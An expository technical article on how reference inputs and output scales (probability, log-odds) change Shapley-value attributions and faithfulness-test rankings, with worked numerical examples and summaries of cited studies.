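# Reference inputs and output scales in tests of feature attribution: can they decide which method looks faithful?

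## What attribution methods compute and how they are tested

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine learning model. They give each part of the input, such as a word in a text or a pixel in a picture, a score for how much it contributed to the output. Lenders in the United States must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses attribution to select those reasons.

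Different methods often give different scores for the same output. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), a study of text classifiers, includes the example of a negative film review that ends "Rating: 4/10". The method HTA gives its highest score to the token "10" (a token is a word or a piece of a word). LIME, an older and widely used method, gives its highest score to "vampire". Either could be right. A numerical rating is strong evidence about a review, but the training data may also have contained many negative reviews of vampire films. The answer depends on which word the classifier relied on, so reading the review more closely does not help.

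Researchers usually test attributions by removing the highlighted words and measuring how far the model's output falls. They must choose what to put in place of the removed words and which scale to measure the output on. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing attributions on language models, reports gaps of up to 44 percentage points between different ways of removing words. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features. If a paper reports that one method beat another but omits these settings, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the method. The question here is how often the settings determine which method wins.

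### Coalition values and the Shapley value

Many attribution methods run the model with some features absent. For a set S of features, the coalition value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The word comes from cooperative game theory, where a coalition is a group of players and v(S) is what they earn together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the earnings of the whole group among its members. Applied to a model with n features, the rule gives feature i the score

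φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to a set that is already there. The first is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. So the Shapley value is a feature's average effect on the coalition value over all orders of arrival.

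A model that outputs the probability that a review is positive might, for the review "never boring", output 0.50 with neither word present, 0.40 with "never" alone, 0.10 with "boring" alone and 0.90 with both (the numbers are invented). Adding "never" first changes the output by −0.10 and adding it second changes it by 0.80, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. For "boring", the changes are −0.40 and 0.50, which average to 0.05. The two Shapley values sum to 0.40, the full change in output from 0.50 to 0.90.

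That last fact, that the scores sum to the difference between the values of the full and empty coalitions, is called efficiency. It is the first of four axioms that the Shapley value satisfies. Symmetry requires two features that add the same amount to every coalition to get the same score. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never adds anything to get a score of zero. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The usual statement of additivity also covers multiplication by a constant.

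Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four axioms, and the example illustrates the proof. Any set of coalition values, measured relative to the empty coalition, can be written as a sum of simple games. Each game has a fixed value when all members of one particular group are present and zero otherwise. Here the game for "never" alone has value −0.10, the game for "boring" alone has value −0.40, and the game for the pair has value 0.90. In each game, the axioms require that members of the group share the value equally and that all other words get zero. Adding the shares gives "never" −0.10 + 0.45 = 0.35 and "boring" −0.40 + 0.45 = 0.05, as before.

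The theorem establishes that there is one fair division of any given set of coalition values v, but it does not determine which v to divide. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which popularized Shapley values in machine learning under the name SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) state their own uniqueness result "for a given simplified input mapping", that is, once a rule for absent features is in place. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) reviewed the rules researchers had used and found that they "give very different results, rendering the uniqueness result meaningless".

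Most models cannot run on an input with missing values, so a rule is needed for filling in absent features. An image network, for example, needs a value for every pixel. The usual solution is to take the missing values from a second input x′, such as an all-black image, which is called the reference input or, in many papers, the baseline. The coalition value is then f(x on S, x′ elsewhere), where f is the model and x is the input to explain. An analyst can also draw many reference inputs from a distribution, such as the training data, and average the outputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, add a third common choice, the conditional value, which averages the model's output over inputs that agree with x on the features in S. These two averages are equal when the features are independent of one another and in general differ when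 they are not. Changing the reference input changes the coalition values and, in general, the Shapley values for the same prediction.

### The scale of the output

Coalition values also depend on which number the analyst reads from the model. A classifier first computes one unbounded number z per class, the raw logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

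with the sum over all classes k. A language model does the same, with every token in its vocabulary as a class. The analyst can take the probability p of the target, its log-probability log p, or its log-odds log(p / (1 − p)). These are increasing functions of one another, so an input with a higher probability also has higher log-odds. They are different output scales for one attributed quantity.

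The target's probability does not determine its raw logit, because adding 5 to every logit raises the target's logit but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. It also does not determine the logit difference, which is the target's logit minus that of another chosen class, unless there are only two classes. In that case, the logit difference equals the target's log-odds.

Shapley values average differences between outputs, so they change when the output scale stretches some differences more than others. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009, but their log-odds (in natural logarithms) are 4.60 and 6.91, a gap of 2.31. Raising a probability of 0.500 by the same 0.009 increases the log-odds by only 0.036. Differences in log-probability are close to differences in probability near 1, where 0.99 and 0.999 become −0.010 and −0.001, and close to differences in log-odds near 0, where 0.01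 and 0.001 become −4.61 and −6.91.

Papers differ in the output scale they use. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, explains the probability of a class. Sarpong and Commey use the logit throughout their survey. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares attributions for internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small on film-review sentiment and measures effects as a logit difference.

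### The main methods

Leave-one-out, the simplest method, removes one feature from the full input and records the drop in the model's output. In the example above, it gives "never" 0.80 and "boring" 0.50. These sum to 1.30, far more than the 0.40 to be divided among the features.

For text, LIME removes random sets of words, weights each altered text by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model with few terms to the resulting outputs. The model's coefficients are the attribution scores. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues grey out patches of similar pixels. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, fits the same kind of regression with different weights. With M features, a coalition (a set of features that are kept) of size s gets the weight (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)), where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the regression uses these weights, covers all coalitions,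 and exactly matches the outputs for the empty and full ones, it returns the Shapley values. Software fits it to a sample of coalitions because M features have 2 to the power M of them.

Other methods use the model's internals. The gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. It needs no reference input, but it does need an output scale. For text, the method takes the derivative with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token, and the analyst reduces the result to one number per token.

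Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), brings the reference input back. It accumulates gradients along the straight line from x′ to x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do with a single reference input.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention weights set how much the representation of one token draws on another. Some researchers read these weights directly as attributions, which requires neither a reference input nor an output scale.

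These different methods also have different biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained classifiers on random strings of 20 periods and commas with random labels, so neither position nor punctuation mark carried information about the label. On the same type of classifier, the plain gradient's top score fell disproportionately at the start of the string. Integrated Gradients spread its top scores more evenly across positions but gave them to periods more often than to commas.

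### Faithfulness and its standard tests

Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), distinguished an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. The word "engrossing" is a plausible reason for labeling a review positive, whether or not the model used it. Nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly, so, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

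For text, the most familiar proxies come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. Write m(·) for the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full text x, and r for the tokens that an attribution ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

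A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness, since removing the important tokens should hurt, and low sufficiency, since keeping only those tokens should hurt little. To avoid depending on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. They also score a random control, in which the ranking of the tokens is arbitrary. Their results for film reviews, all on one classifier, were these:

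| Source of the ranking | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random control | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, LIME agrees least with the human highlights (plausibility) but does best on both faithfulness scores. Attention and gradient swap ranks between the last two columns. The margins there are 0.013 and 0.015 in probability, so a small change in the settings could close them. DeYoung and colleagues say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

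For pictures the standard tests are deletion and insertion, from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Both follow the model's output as pixels disappear or appear in ranked order, and both take the area under the resulting curve. With d pixels and p for the probability of the predicted class, the areas are approximately

deletion = (1/d) Σ p(x with the top i pixels replaced)

insertion = (1/d) Σ p(an empty canvas with the top i pixels of x restored)

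with i running from 1 to d. Low is good for deletion and high is good for insertion.

In all these formulas, the terms inside the parentheses ("without r", "r alone", "replaced", "an empty canvas") give the replacement rule, the test's counterpart to the reference input. The choice of m or p outside the parentheses sets the output scale. The ERASER scores delete tokens and use the probability. Someone who inserts a mask token instead of deleting tokens, or who subtracts log-odds instead of probabilities, computes a different number but can still publish it as comprehensiveness.

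Petsiuk and colleagues use a different replacement rule for each test. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the picture, partly because this gave every method higher scores. The deletion test fills the removed pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings, so blurring would hardly lower the output.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) still follow this convention as the standard in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, although their formal definition leaves both the masking operation and the output measure open. They give the logit of the predicted class as an example of an output measure and cite *RISE* for it, but Petsiuk and colleagues used the probability in that paper. Their deletion curve also removes the least important features first, the reverse of the order in *RISE*, so two papers that use the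 same name for a test may not have run the same one.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

Removing features often produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. Petsiuk and colleagues note that restoring an oval region of a photograph on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to assign a high probability to "balloon" because of the region's outline. The same problem occurs in tabular data with correlated features. In Sarpong and Commey's example, two features are always equal, so a coalition containing only one of them can require a combination of values that never occurs.

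The output may therefore fall after a removal because the missing words mattered or because the model behaves erratically on broken text, and the score does not separate the two causes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that an intervention is valid only if the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. By that standard, most removal tests on ordinary models are invalid.

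*ICE* includes an option to replace removed words with tokens drawn from the same distribution as the original text, which keeps the input closer to normal. But the new tokens may carry some of the same evidence as the old ones, and then the test underestimates how much the removed words mattered. Attribution methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP face the same difficulty because they also run the model on altered inputs. When a method and a test use the same replacement rule, the method's scores already reflect the model's odd behaviour on the inputs that the test will use, and the method may do well partly for that reason.

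## How the reference input changes Shapley values

The three common rules for filling in absent features go by these names:

single-reference: v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere), for one reference input x′

interventional: v(S) = the average of f(x on S, X′ elsewhere), where X′ is a random draw from a distribution D

conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over draws X from D that agree with x on S

For the interventional value, the analyst draws X′ without regard to x, so the spliced input can combine one person's age with another person's employment history. For the conditional value, the analyst uses only draws that match x on the features in S, so an age of 35 never appears with an employment history that no 35-year-old has.

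The interventional and conditional values generally differ unless the features are independent. If D contains only one input, the interventional value equals the single-reference value. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value, but KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP (a fast version for decision trees) typically compute the interventional one, as Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. One reason to prefer the interventional value is that computing it for a decision tree and a finite dataset takes polynomial time, while computing the conditional value is NP-hard.

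### A reversal in a linear model

The model f = 3a + 2b outputs 22 at the input a = 4, b = 5. With the reference (0, 0), the empty coalition has value 0, a alone has 12, b alone has 10, and both together have 22. In either order, adding a raises the output by 12 and adding b raises it by 10, so the Shapley values are 12 for a and 10 for b.

With the reference (3, 3), the four values are 15, 18, 19 and 22, so a now contributes 3 and b contributes 4, reversing their order. The model is linear, its features do not interact, and the calculation is exact, so the reversal comes entirely from the change of reference. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the reference. For a and b, those distances are 4 and 5 from (0, 0), but 1 and 2 from (3, 3), where b's larger distance outweighs its smaller coefficient. In general, b contributes more than a when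 3a′ − 2b′ exceeds 2, where (a′, b′) is the reference.

A feature that equals its reference value gets a score of zero, whatever its coefficient, and this holds for nonlinear models too. So when Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained an image classifier with an all-black reference, dark pixels received little credit, even in pictures that were mostly dark. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images instead, dark pixels received a large share of the credit. They judged the second result more sensible by looking at the pictures.

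### Averaging over references

Suppose D consists of m equally likely references, and let v_j be the single-reference coalition value for reference number j. By definition, the interventional value is the mean of these, v(S) = (1/m) Σ v_j(S). The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of S, so the mean passes through the sum:

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × (1/m) Σ [ v_j(S with i added) − v_j(S) ] = (1/m) Σ φ_j(i)

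w(S) is that weight, and φ_j(i) is feature i's Shapley value with reference j alone. An interventional Shapley value is therefore the mean of single-reference Shapley values. In the linear example, with (0, 0) and (3, 3) as equally weighted references, the Shapley values are 7.5 for a and 7 for b.

For a linear model, using the mean reference (1.5, 1.5) gives the same two Shapley values as averaging over the references. This shortcut is not reliable for other models. If f is the product a × b and the input is (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5 with the reference (0, 0) and 0 with the reference (1, 1), for an average of 0.25. The mean reference (0.5, 0.5) gives each feature 0.375 instead. A nonlinear output scale can cause the same discrepancy in a model that is otherwise linear.

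An average can also hide references that lead to very different scores. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) imagine a moving company that scores job applicants. Half of the applicants are men who are good lifters, 40 percent are men who are not, and 10 percent are women who are not. One model recommends all men, and another recommends only men who are good lifters. Both give a man who is a good lifter a score of 1. The table shows the Shapley values for that applicant. The last three rows are from Merrick and Taly, and the first two follow from the definitions.

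| Rule for absent features | Model "men": male | Model "men": lifting | Model "men who lift": male | Model "men who lift": lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reference: a woman who is not a good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Single reference: a man who is not a good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional, all applicants | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Interventional, all four combinations equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
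| Conditional, all applicants | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The third row is a weighted average of the two rows above it and the zeros that result when the reference is another male good lifter. For the model that requires both qualities, 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 gives 0.05 for being male, and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 gives 0.45 for lifting. Although the model rejects every woman, being male scores only 0.05 because nine in ten references are men.

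### Compared with what?

Merrick and Taly conclude that an attribution explains why the model's output for an input differs from its outputs for the references. Explaining why the company chose this man over a woman requires a different reference from explaining why it chose him over another man, and neither reference gives a better approximation of some true score.

Chen and colleagues show how much the choice of references can matter with a neural network that uses health survey data to predict death within fifteen years. When they explain the prediction for a 74-year-old man using references from the whole survey, age and sex dominate because the references include many women and younger people. With older men as references, sex no longer contributes, age matters less and physical activity matters much more. Chen and colleagues argue that an epidemiologist would rarely compare a man of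 74 with the general population.

The choice of reference can also depend on who receives the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could choose a reference that matches the applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age. Those features then score zero, and the explanation covers only features the applicant could change. A reader unaware of this choice could wrongly conclude that the model ignores age.

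A removal test does not settle which reference is right. Chen and colleagues ran one on the mortality model, replacing the top-ranked features of older men with the average values for older men. Attributions that used a similar group as the reference did much better than those that used the general population. But the test's replacement values came from nearly the same baseline as the better-scoring attributions, so the advantage could shrink or reverse if general-population averages were used instead.

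### Credit for a feature the model never uses

In the conditional row of the table, lifting gets the same attribution as being male for the model that recommends all men, even though that model ignores lifting. This happens because every good lifter among the applicants is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict that the model will output 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi base their case against the uniqueness argument on examples like this. In one, the model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. One rare input has x = 5 and y = 5, and in all others x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. The average output is about 2.5. Once either feature is known to be 5, the conditional value rises to 25, so x and y each get half of the 22.5 increase. The dummy axiom holds for the coalition values, since x does change v(S), but most readers take the axiom to be about the model, where it fails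 because x gets credit without being used.

The same effect appears in real data. A linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to records of 442 patients, had coefficients of zero for seven of its ten features, yet all seven received nonzero conditional Shapley values. Conditioning on raw data can also fail to distinguish between features when values rarely repeat. If a patient shares no measurements with any other patient, fixing a single feature leaves only that patient in the average. The first feature fixed then receives all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature an equal score. Smoothing the data helps, but the scores change with the amount of smoothing.

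Sundararajan and Najmi instead prove a uniqueness theorem for single-reference Shapley values, with axioms that apply to f itself, so a feature that f doesn't use always scores zero. But the theorem applies to a reference that has already been chosen, so it can't be used to choose between (0, 0) and (3, 3) in the linear example.

Supporters of conditioning reply that an unused feature can deserve credit. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) uses the term "indirect influence" for the debate over whether a feature should count when it affects the output only through what it reveals about other features. An auditor looking for discrimination may well want it to count. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned a copy to depend less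 on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5 percent of the data. In the copy, the interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores were similar for both networks. The zero is informative for an auditor checking whether the network uses the sex column, but misleading for one checking whether its decisions still differ by sex.

Frye and colleagues also object that interventional values depend on how the model treats inputs that never occur. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features. In normal points, all 20 features cluster around the same number, either 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five cluster around the other number. A detector learned to separate the two perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Interventional Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise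 level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional failures came from splicing a point near 0 with a reference near 1, which creates a new outlier that the detector flags.

This is strong evidence against drawing references from the whole dataset, but weaker evidence against interventional values in general. If all references came from the cluster that the other 15 features belong to, replacing those 15 would change little, and the first five would get nearly all the credit. Chen and colleagues also suggest that a narrower reference group could produce fewer unrealistic inputs.

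Correlated features cause disagreement even in linear models, where Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations". Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, offer a compromise that starts from the interventional value but fills in only combinations that the known rules of the data allow. In one of their examples, a is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and b is half of a, rounded up. Applying their formulas to f = 3a + 2b at a = 8, b = 4 gives these scores, with the conditional values worked out from the definition:

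| Rule for absent features | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 10.5 | 3 |
| RelShap (a determines b) | 12 | 1.5 |
| Conditional | 7.5 | 6 |

All three pairs sum to 13.5, the difference between the output of 32 and its average of 18.5. RelShap moves half of b's credit to a because knowing a determines b. Conditioning also moves credit from a to b, because b = 4 implies that a is 7 or 8.

Lee and colleagues also constructed a test with a known answer. Their model's output depends only on age, except for an extra term involving life stage ("young", "middle" or "older") that is active only for impossible combinations, such as age 35 with "older". Impossible combinations made up 31.8 percent of KernelSHAP's coalitions, and the method gave life stage more credit as the extra term grew. They still made up 4.8 percent of the coalitions from an estimated conditional method. RelShap produced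 none and always ranked age first. Whether RelShap's ranking is correct depends on the purpose. Life stage never affects a prediction for a real applicant, but a programmer checking the function for hidden terms would want to know that it contains one.

Some researchers reject conditioning outright. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) equates interventional averaging with Pearl's do-operator, the standard notation in causal inference for setting a variable from outside. It calls conditioning "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features because it treats correlation as causation. That argument succeeds if the aim is to learn how changing an input would affect the model's output, but it is weaker if the aim is to learn what information the output carries. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also argues that the choice depends on the aim, and concludes from two applications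 that neither option is right in general. Faithfulness concerns what the model does, so the interventional value is better suited to judging it, provided that the references do not produce inputs too far from the training data.

### Sampling noise and changed references

Software usually averages over a sample of references, often called background data, rather than a whole dataset, and the scores vary with the sample. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that gives one applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. One run of KernelSHAP lists the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top features. Another run on the same model and applicant lists savings, checking account status and credit history.

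To find out how common this is, they trained five types of model on four datasets of 392 to 45,960 people. They kept each trained model fixed, drew 100 reference rows from the training data in each of five runs, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each test case. For a transformer designed for tables, the top three features differed in 24 to 30 percent of comparisons on three of the datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers, the top three differed in 49 percent of comparisons and the top feature differed in 42.9 percent. The scores moved little, but many were probably so close together that small shifts reordered them.

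This is mostly sampling noise. All five draws come from the same training data, so the runs estimate the same interventional Shapley values and agree more closely as the samples grow. With 1,600 reference rows instead of 100, the disagreement fell from 49 percent to 19 percent. Using every training row reduced it to roughly zero on the smallest dataset, but left about 9 to 13 percent for the neural networks on a German credit dataset. Some of the variation in the study comes from KernelSHAP's own sampling, which covered at most 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions possible with 16 features.

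Hwang and colleagues also tried a common shortcut that replaces the training data with 100 cluster centres. Runs with this shortcut agreed closely with one another, but the cluster centres form a different distribution from the training data and therefore define different Shapley values. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those computed with the full training data in 89 percent of comparisons when using cluster centres, and in 6 percent when using random samples of 100 rows. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the shift caused by the cluster centres, although it would reveal the noise in the random samples.

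Lee and colleagues, by contrast, write that the choice of reference data has "negligible impact" when the training data and the full data have similar distributions. They make this claim to justify a design choice, and it covers only the choice between drawing references from the training rows and drawing them from the training and test rows together. Two large samples from one distribution give nearly equal averages, which fits the drop from 49 to 19 percent. The claim does not extend to samples of 100 rows, where noise can reorder close scores, to replacing the general population with older men, or to changing how references combine with the input. In the same paper, restricting the spliced inputs to possible combinations replaced, on average, nearly one of the top three features.

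The argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the references to get a particular result. *RelShap* cites *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022), which demonstrates an attack that violates this assumption. The attack does not change the model and targets the score of one sensitive feature, such as sex. It computes that feature's score for each candidate reference, then samples some candidates more often than others to shift the average. To avoid detection, it checks its samples against a statistical test for suspicious differences in the model's outputs.

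The linear example shows why reweighting works. If (3, 3) makes up a share w of the references and (0, 0) makes up the rest, a scores 12 − 9w and b scores 10 − 6w. At equal shares, a scores 7.5 and b scores 7. When w exceeds two-thirds, b scores higher than a, even though every reference is a real data point and the model has not changed.

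## How the output scale changes Shapley values

After fixing the reference inputs, an analyst must still choose an output scale. Some changes of scale are harmless. If every coalition value v(S) becomes c × v(S) + d, the d cancels in the differences between coalition values, so every Shapley value is multiplied by c. Switching from fractions to percentages multiplies them by 100, and switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies them by 1.44. In a model with two classes, explaining the probability of the other class changes only the signs of the Shapley values.

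Switching from probability to log-odds can change how features rank because the transform is nonlinear. It stretches differences near 0 and 1 far more than differences near 0.5, so a feature that moves the prediction near 0 or 1 can come to rank above one that moves it near 0.5.

### A game with three words

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that a review is positive, depending on which of three words A, B and C are present (the numbers are invented):

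| Words present | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| A, B | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A, C | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| B, C | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A, B, C | 0.995 | 5.29 |

With three features, the Shapley formula gives weight 1/3 to adding a word to nothing, 1/6 to adding it to each single word, and 1/3 to adding it last. For A and B the sums look like this, where "the other word" is B in A's columns and A in B's:

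| Already present | Weight | A adds, probability | B adds, probability | A adds, log-odds | B adds, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| the other word | 1/6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2.40 | 0.75 |
| C and the other word | 1/3 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 2.35 | 0.70 |
| **Shapley value** | | 0.055 | 0.085 | 1.29 | 0.67 |

The same calculation for C gives 0.40/3 + 0.44/6 + 0.30/6 + 0.295/3 = 0.355 in probability, and 3.33 in log-odds. C ranks first on both scales, but A and B swap places.

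B has almost the same effect in log-odds everywhere, roughly doubling the odds of a positive review whatever else is in the text. A has little effect on the odds without C, but multiplies them by about 11 when C is present. This raises the probability by only 0.09, from 0.90 to 0.99, because it has almost no room left to rise. In a text without C, B raises the probability by 0.15, because the probability is near 0.5 and has more room to change.

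Log-probability agrees with probability here, with scores of 0.075 for A, 0.138 for B and 0.474 for C. Since the log-odds equal log p − log(1 − p) and Shapley values are additive, A's log-odds score of 1.29 splits into 0.075 from log p and 1.21 from −log(1 − p). Nearly all of A's credit in log-odds therefore comes from making a negative verdict less likely, for example by cutting its probability from 0.10 to 0.01. Whether to treat that cut as a small drop of 0.09 or a tenfold reduction depends on what the reader cares about.

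The probability scores can also change while the classifier's predicted classes stay the same. Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common correction for overconfident models. In a two-class model, this divides every log-odds difference by that constant, so the log-odds scores keep their order. But the probabilities change nonlinearly, so the probability scores can change order. If the constant is 2 in the three-word game, A gets 0.080 and B gets 0.058 on the probability scale, so A now ranks above B, as it does on the log-odds scale. An analyst who recalibrates a model and explains it again in probabilities could mistake this reordering for a change in what the model relies on.

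### When the order is safe

A short derivation shows when a swap like this is possible. Take any set S that contains neither A nor B. In the formula for φ(A), S appears once with A joining S alone and once with A joining S and B together. The formula for φ(B) has the matching pair. When one subtracts φ(B) from φ(A), the terms for S alone and for S with both words cancel, which leaves

φ(A) − φ(B) = Σ u(S) × [ v(S with A) − v(S with B) ]

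where u(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, and the sum runs over all sets S that contain neither word. All the weights u(S) are positive.

Suppose that adding A to any such S gives at least as high an output as adding B. An increasing transform keeps v(S with A) at or above v(S with B), so on any increasing scale every bracket is zero or positive and A's score cannot fall below B's.

This explains why C stays first. C gives a higher output than A both alone (0.90 against 0.55) and with B present (0.95 against 0.70), and it also exceeds B in both corresponding comparisons. In probability, A's Shapley value minus B's is ½ (0.55 − 0.65) + ½ (0.99 − 0.95) = −0.03. In log-odds, the first gap is about 4 times as large and the second about 41 times, so the total becomes positive.

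The order of A and B can therefore reverse only if features interact, so that adding A to a set of other features gives a higher output than adding B for some sets and a lower output for others. If the features add up on some increasing scale, the gap between A and B has the same sign for every set, and their order stays the same on all increasing scales. Logistic regression, which adds up its features in log-odds, has this property when the analyst uses a single reference input. The order can also stay the same when features interact.

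The argument applies only to signed scores. Many analysts rank features by absolute score, and that ranking can change with the output scale even in a logistic regression with one reference. Suppose the model's output at the reference is a probability of 0.5, and three features contribute +2, −2.1 and +2 in log-odds. The negative feature ranks first by absolute score. In probability, the scores are +0.336, −0.303 and +0.336, so the negative feature ranks last. When both positive features are present, the output is so close to 1 that the negative feature lowers it by only 0.11.

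The sign of a score can change as well. If "quite brilliant" gets 0.98, "brilliant" alone gets 0.90, "quite" alone gets 0.40 and an empty text gets 0.50, then "quite" lowers the output by 0.10 when it comes first and raises it by 0.08 when it comes second. Its Shapley value in probability is −0.01. In log-odds, the changes are −0.41 and +1.69, so its Shapley value is +0.64. A reader who saw only the probability value would conclude that the word counted slightly against the review, while a reader who saw only the log-odds value would conclude that it counted clearly in the review's favour. This sign change also requires an interaction, because a feature that never lowers the output cannot get a negative score on any increasing scale.

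Leave-one-out largely avoids the problem. It compares every removal with the same full input, so the feature whose removal leaves the lowest output has the highest score on every increasing scale. In the three-word game, removing A leaves 0.95 and removing B leaves 0.99, so A scores higher than B in both probability and log-odds. The ranking by Shapley values can change with the scale because they average differences measured from many starting outputs. That averaging is also the reason for using them, since leave-one-out misses evidence that two features share.

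### Averaging before or after the transform

So far, each coalition has had one fixed output. With a distribution of references, a coalition's value is an average. The analyst can average the log-odds, or average the probabilities and convert the result to log-odds, and the two methods give different values. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a case in which, once part of an applicant's record is known, the log-odds of default are equally likely to be 0 or 4. The average of the log-odds is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.500 and 0.982, average to 0.741, which converts to log-odds of 1.05.

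Someone who wants to know how much a piece of information changes the risk of default has to average the probabilities before converting to log-odds, so only 1.05 is right for this purpose. It corresponds to a probability of 74.1 percent, and if the model is accurate, that is the share of applicants with that partial record who will default. Log-odds of 2 correspond to 88.1 percent, which is not the group's default rate.

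The choice of output scale can also reverse the ranking of features, even if the model has no interactions. Suppose a logistic model has log-odds a + b, the input to explain is (0, 0), and the references (−4, −1) and (0, −2) are equally likely.

| Features kept | Log-odds with each reference | Average log-odds | Average probability | Log-odds of the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5 and −2 | −3.5 | 0.063 | −2.70 |
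| a | −1 and −2 | −1.5 | 0.194 | −1.42 |
| b | −4 and 0 | −2.0 | 0.259 | −1.05 |
| both | 0 and 0 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.00 |
| **Shapley value of a** | | 2.00 | 0.186 | 1.16 |
| **Shapley value of b** | | 1.50 | 0.251 | 1.54 |

A paper could report the scores from either the average log-odds or the log-odds of the average probability as "SHAP values in log-odds", although a leads in the first and b in the second. The derivation above guarantees that an order is preserved only when the transform comes after the averaging, which is why b leads both in average probability and in its log-odds. A transform that comes before the averaging can change the order. In this example, the output at −4 is far below the output at 0 in log-odds, but its probability is already close to zero and could hardly fall further. A feature cannot fall behind another in either case if it does at least as well in every coalition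 with every single reference.

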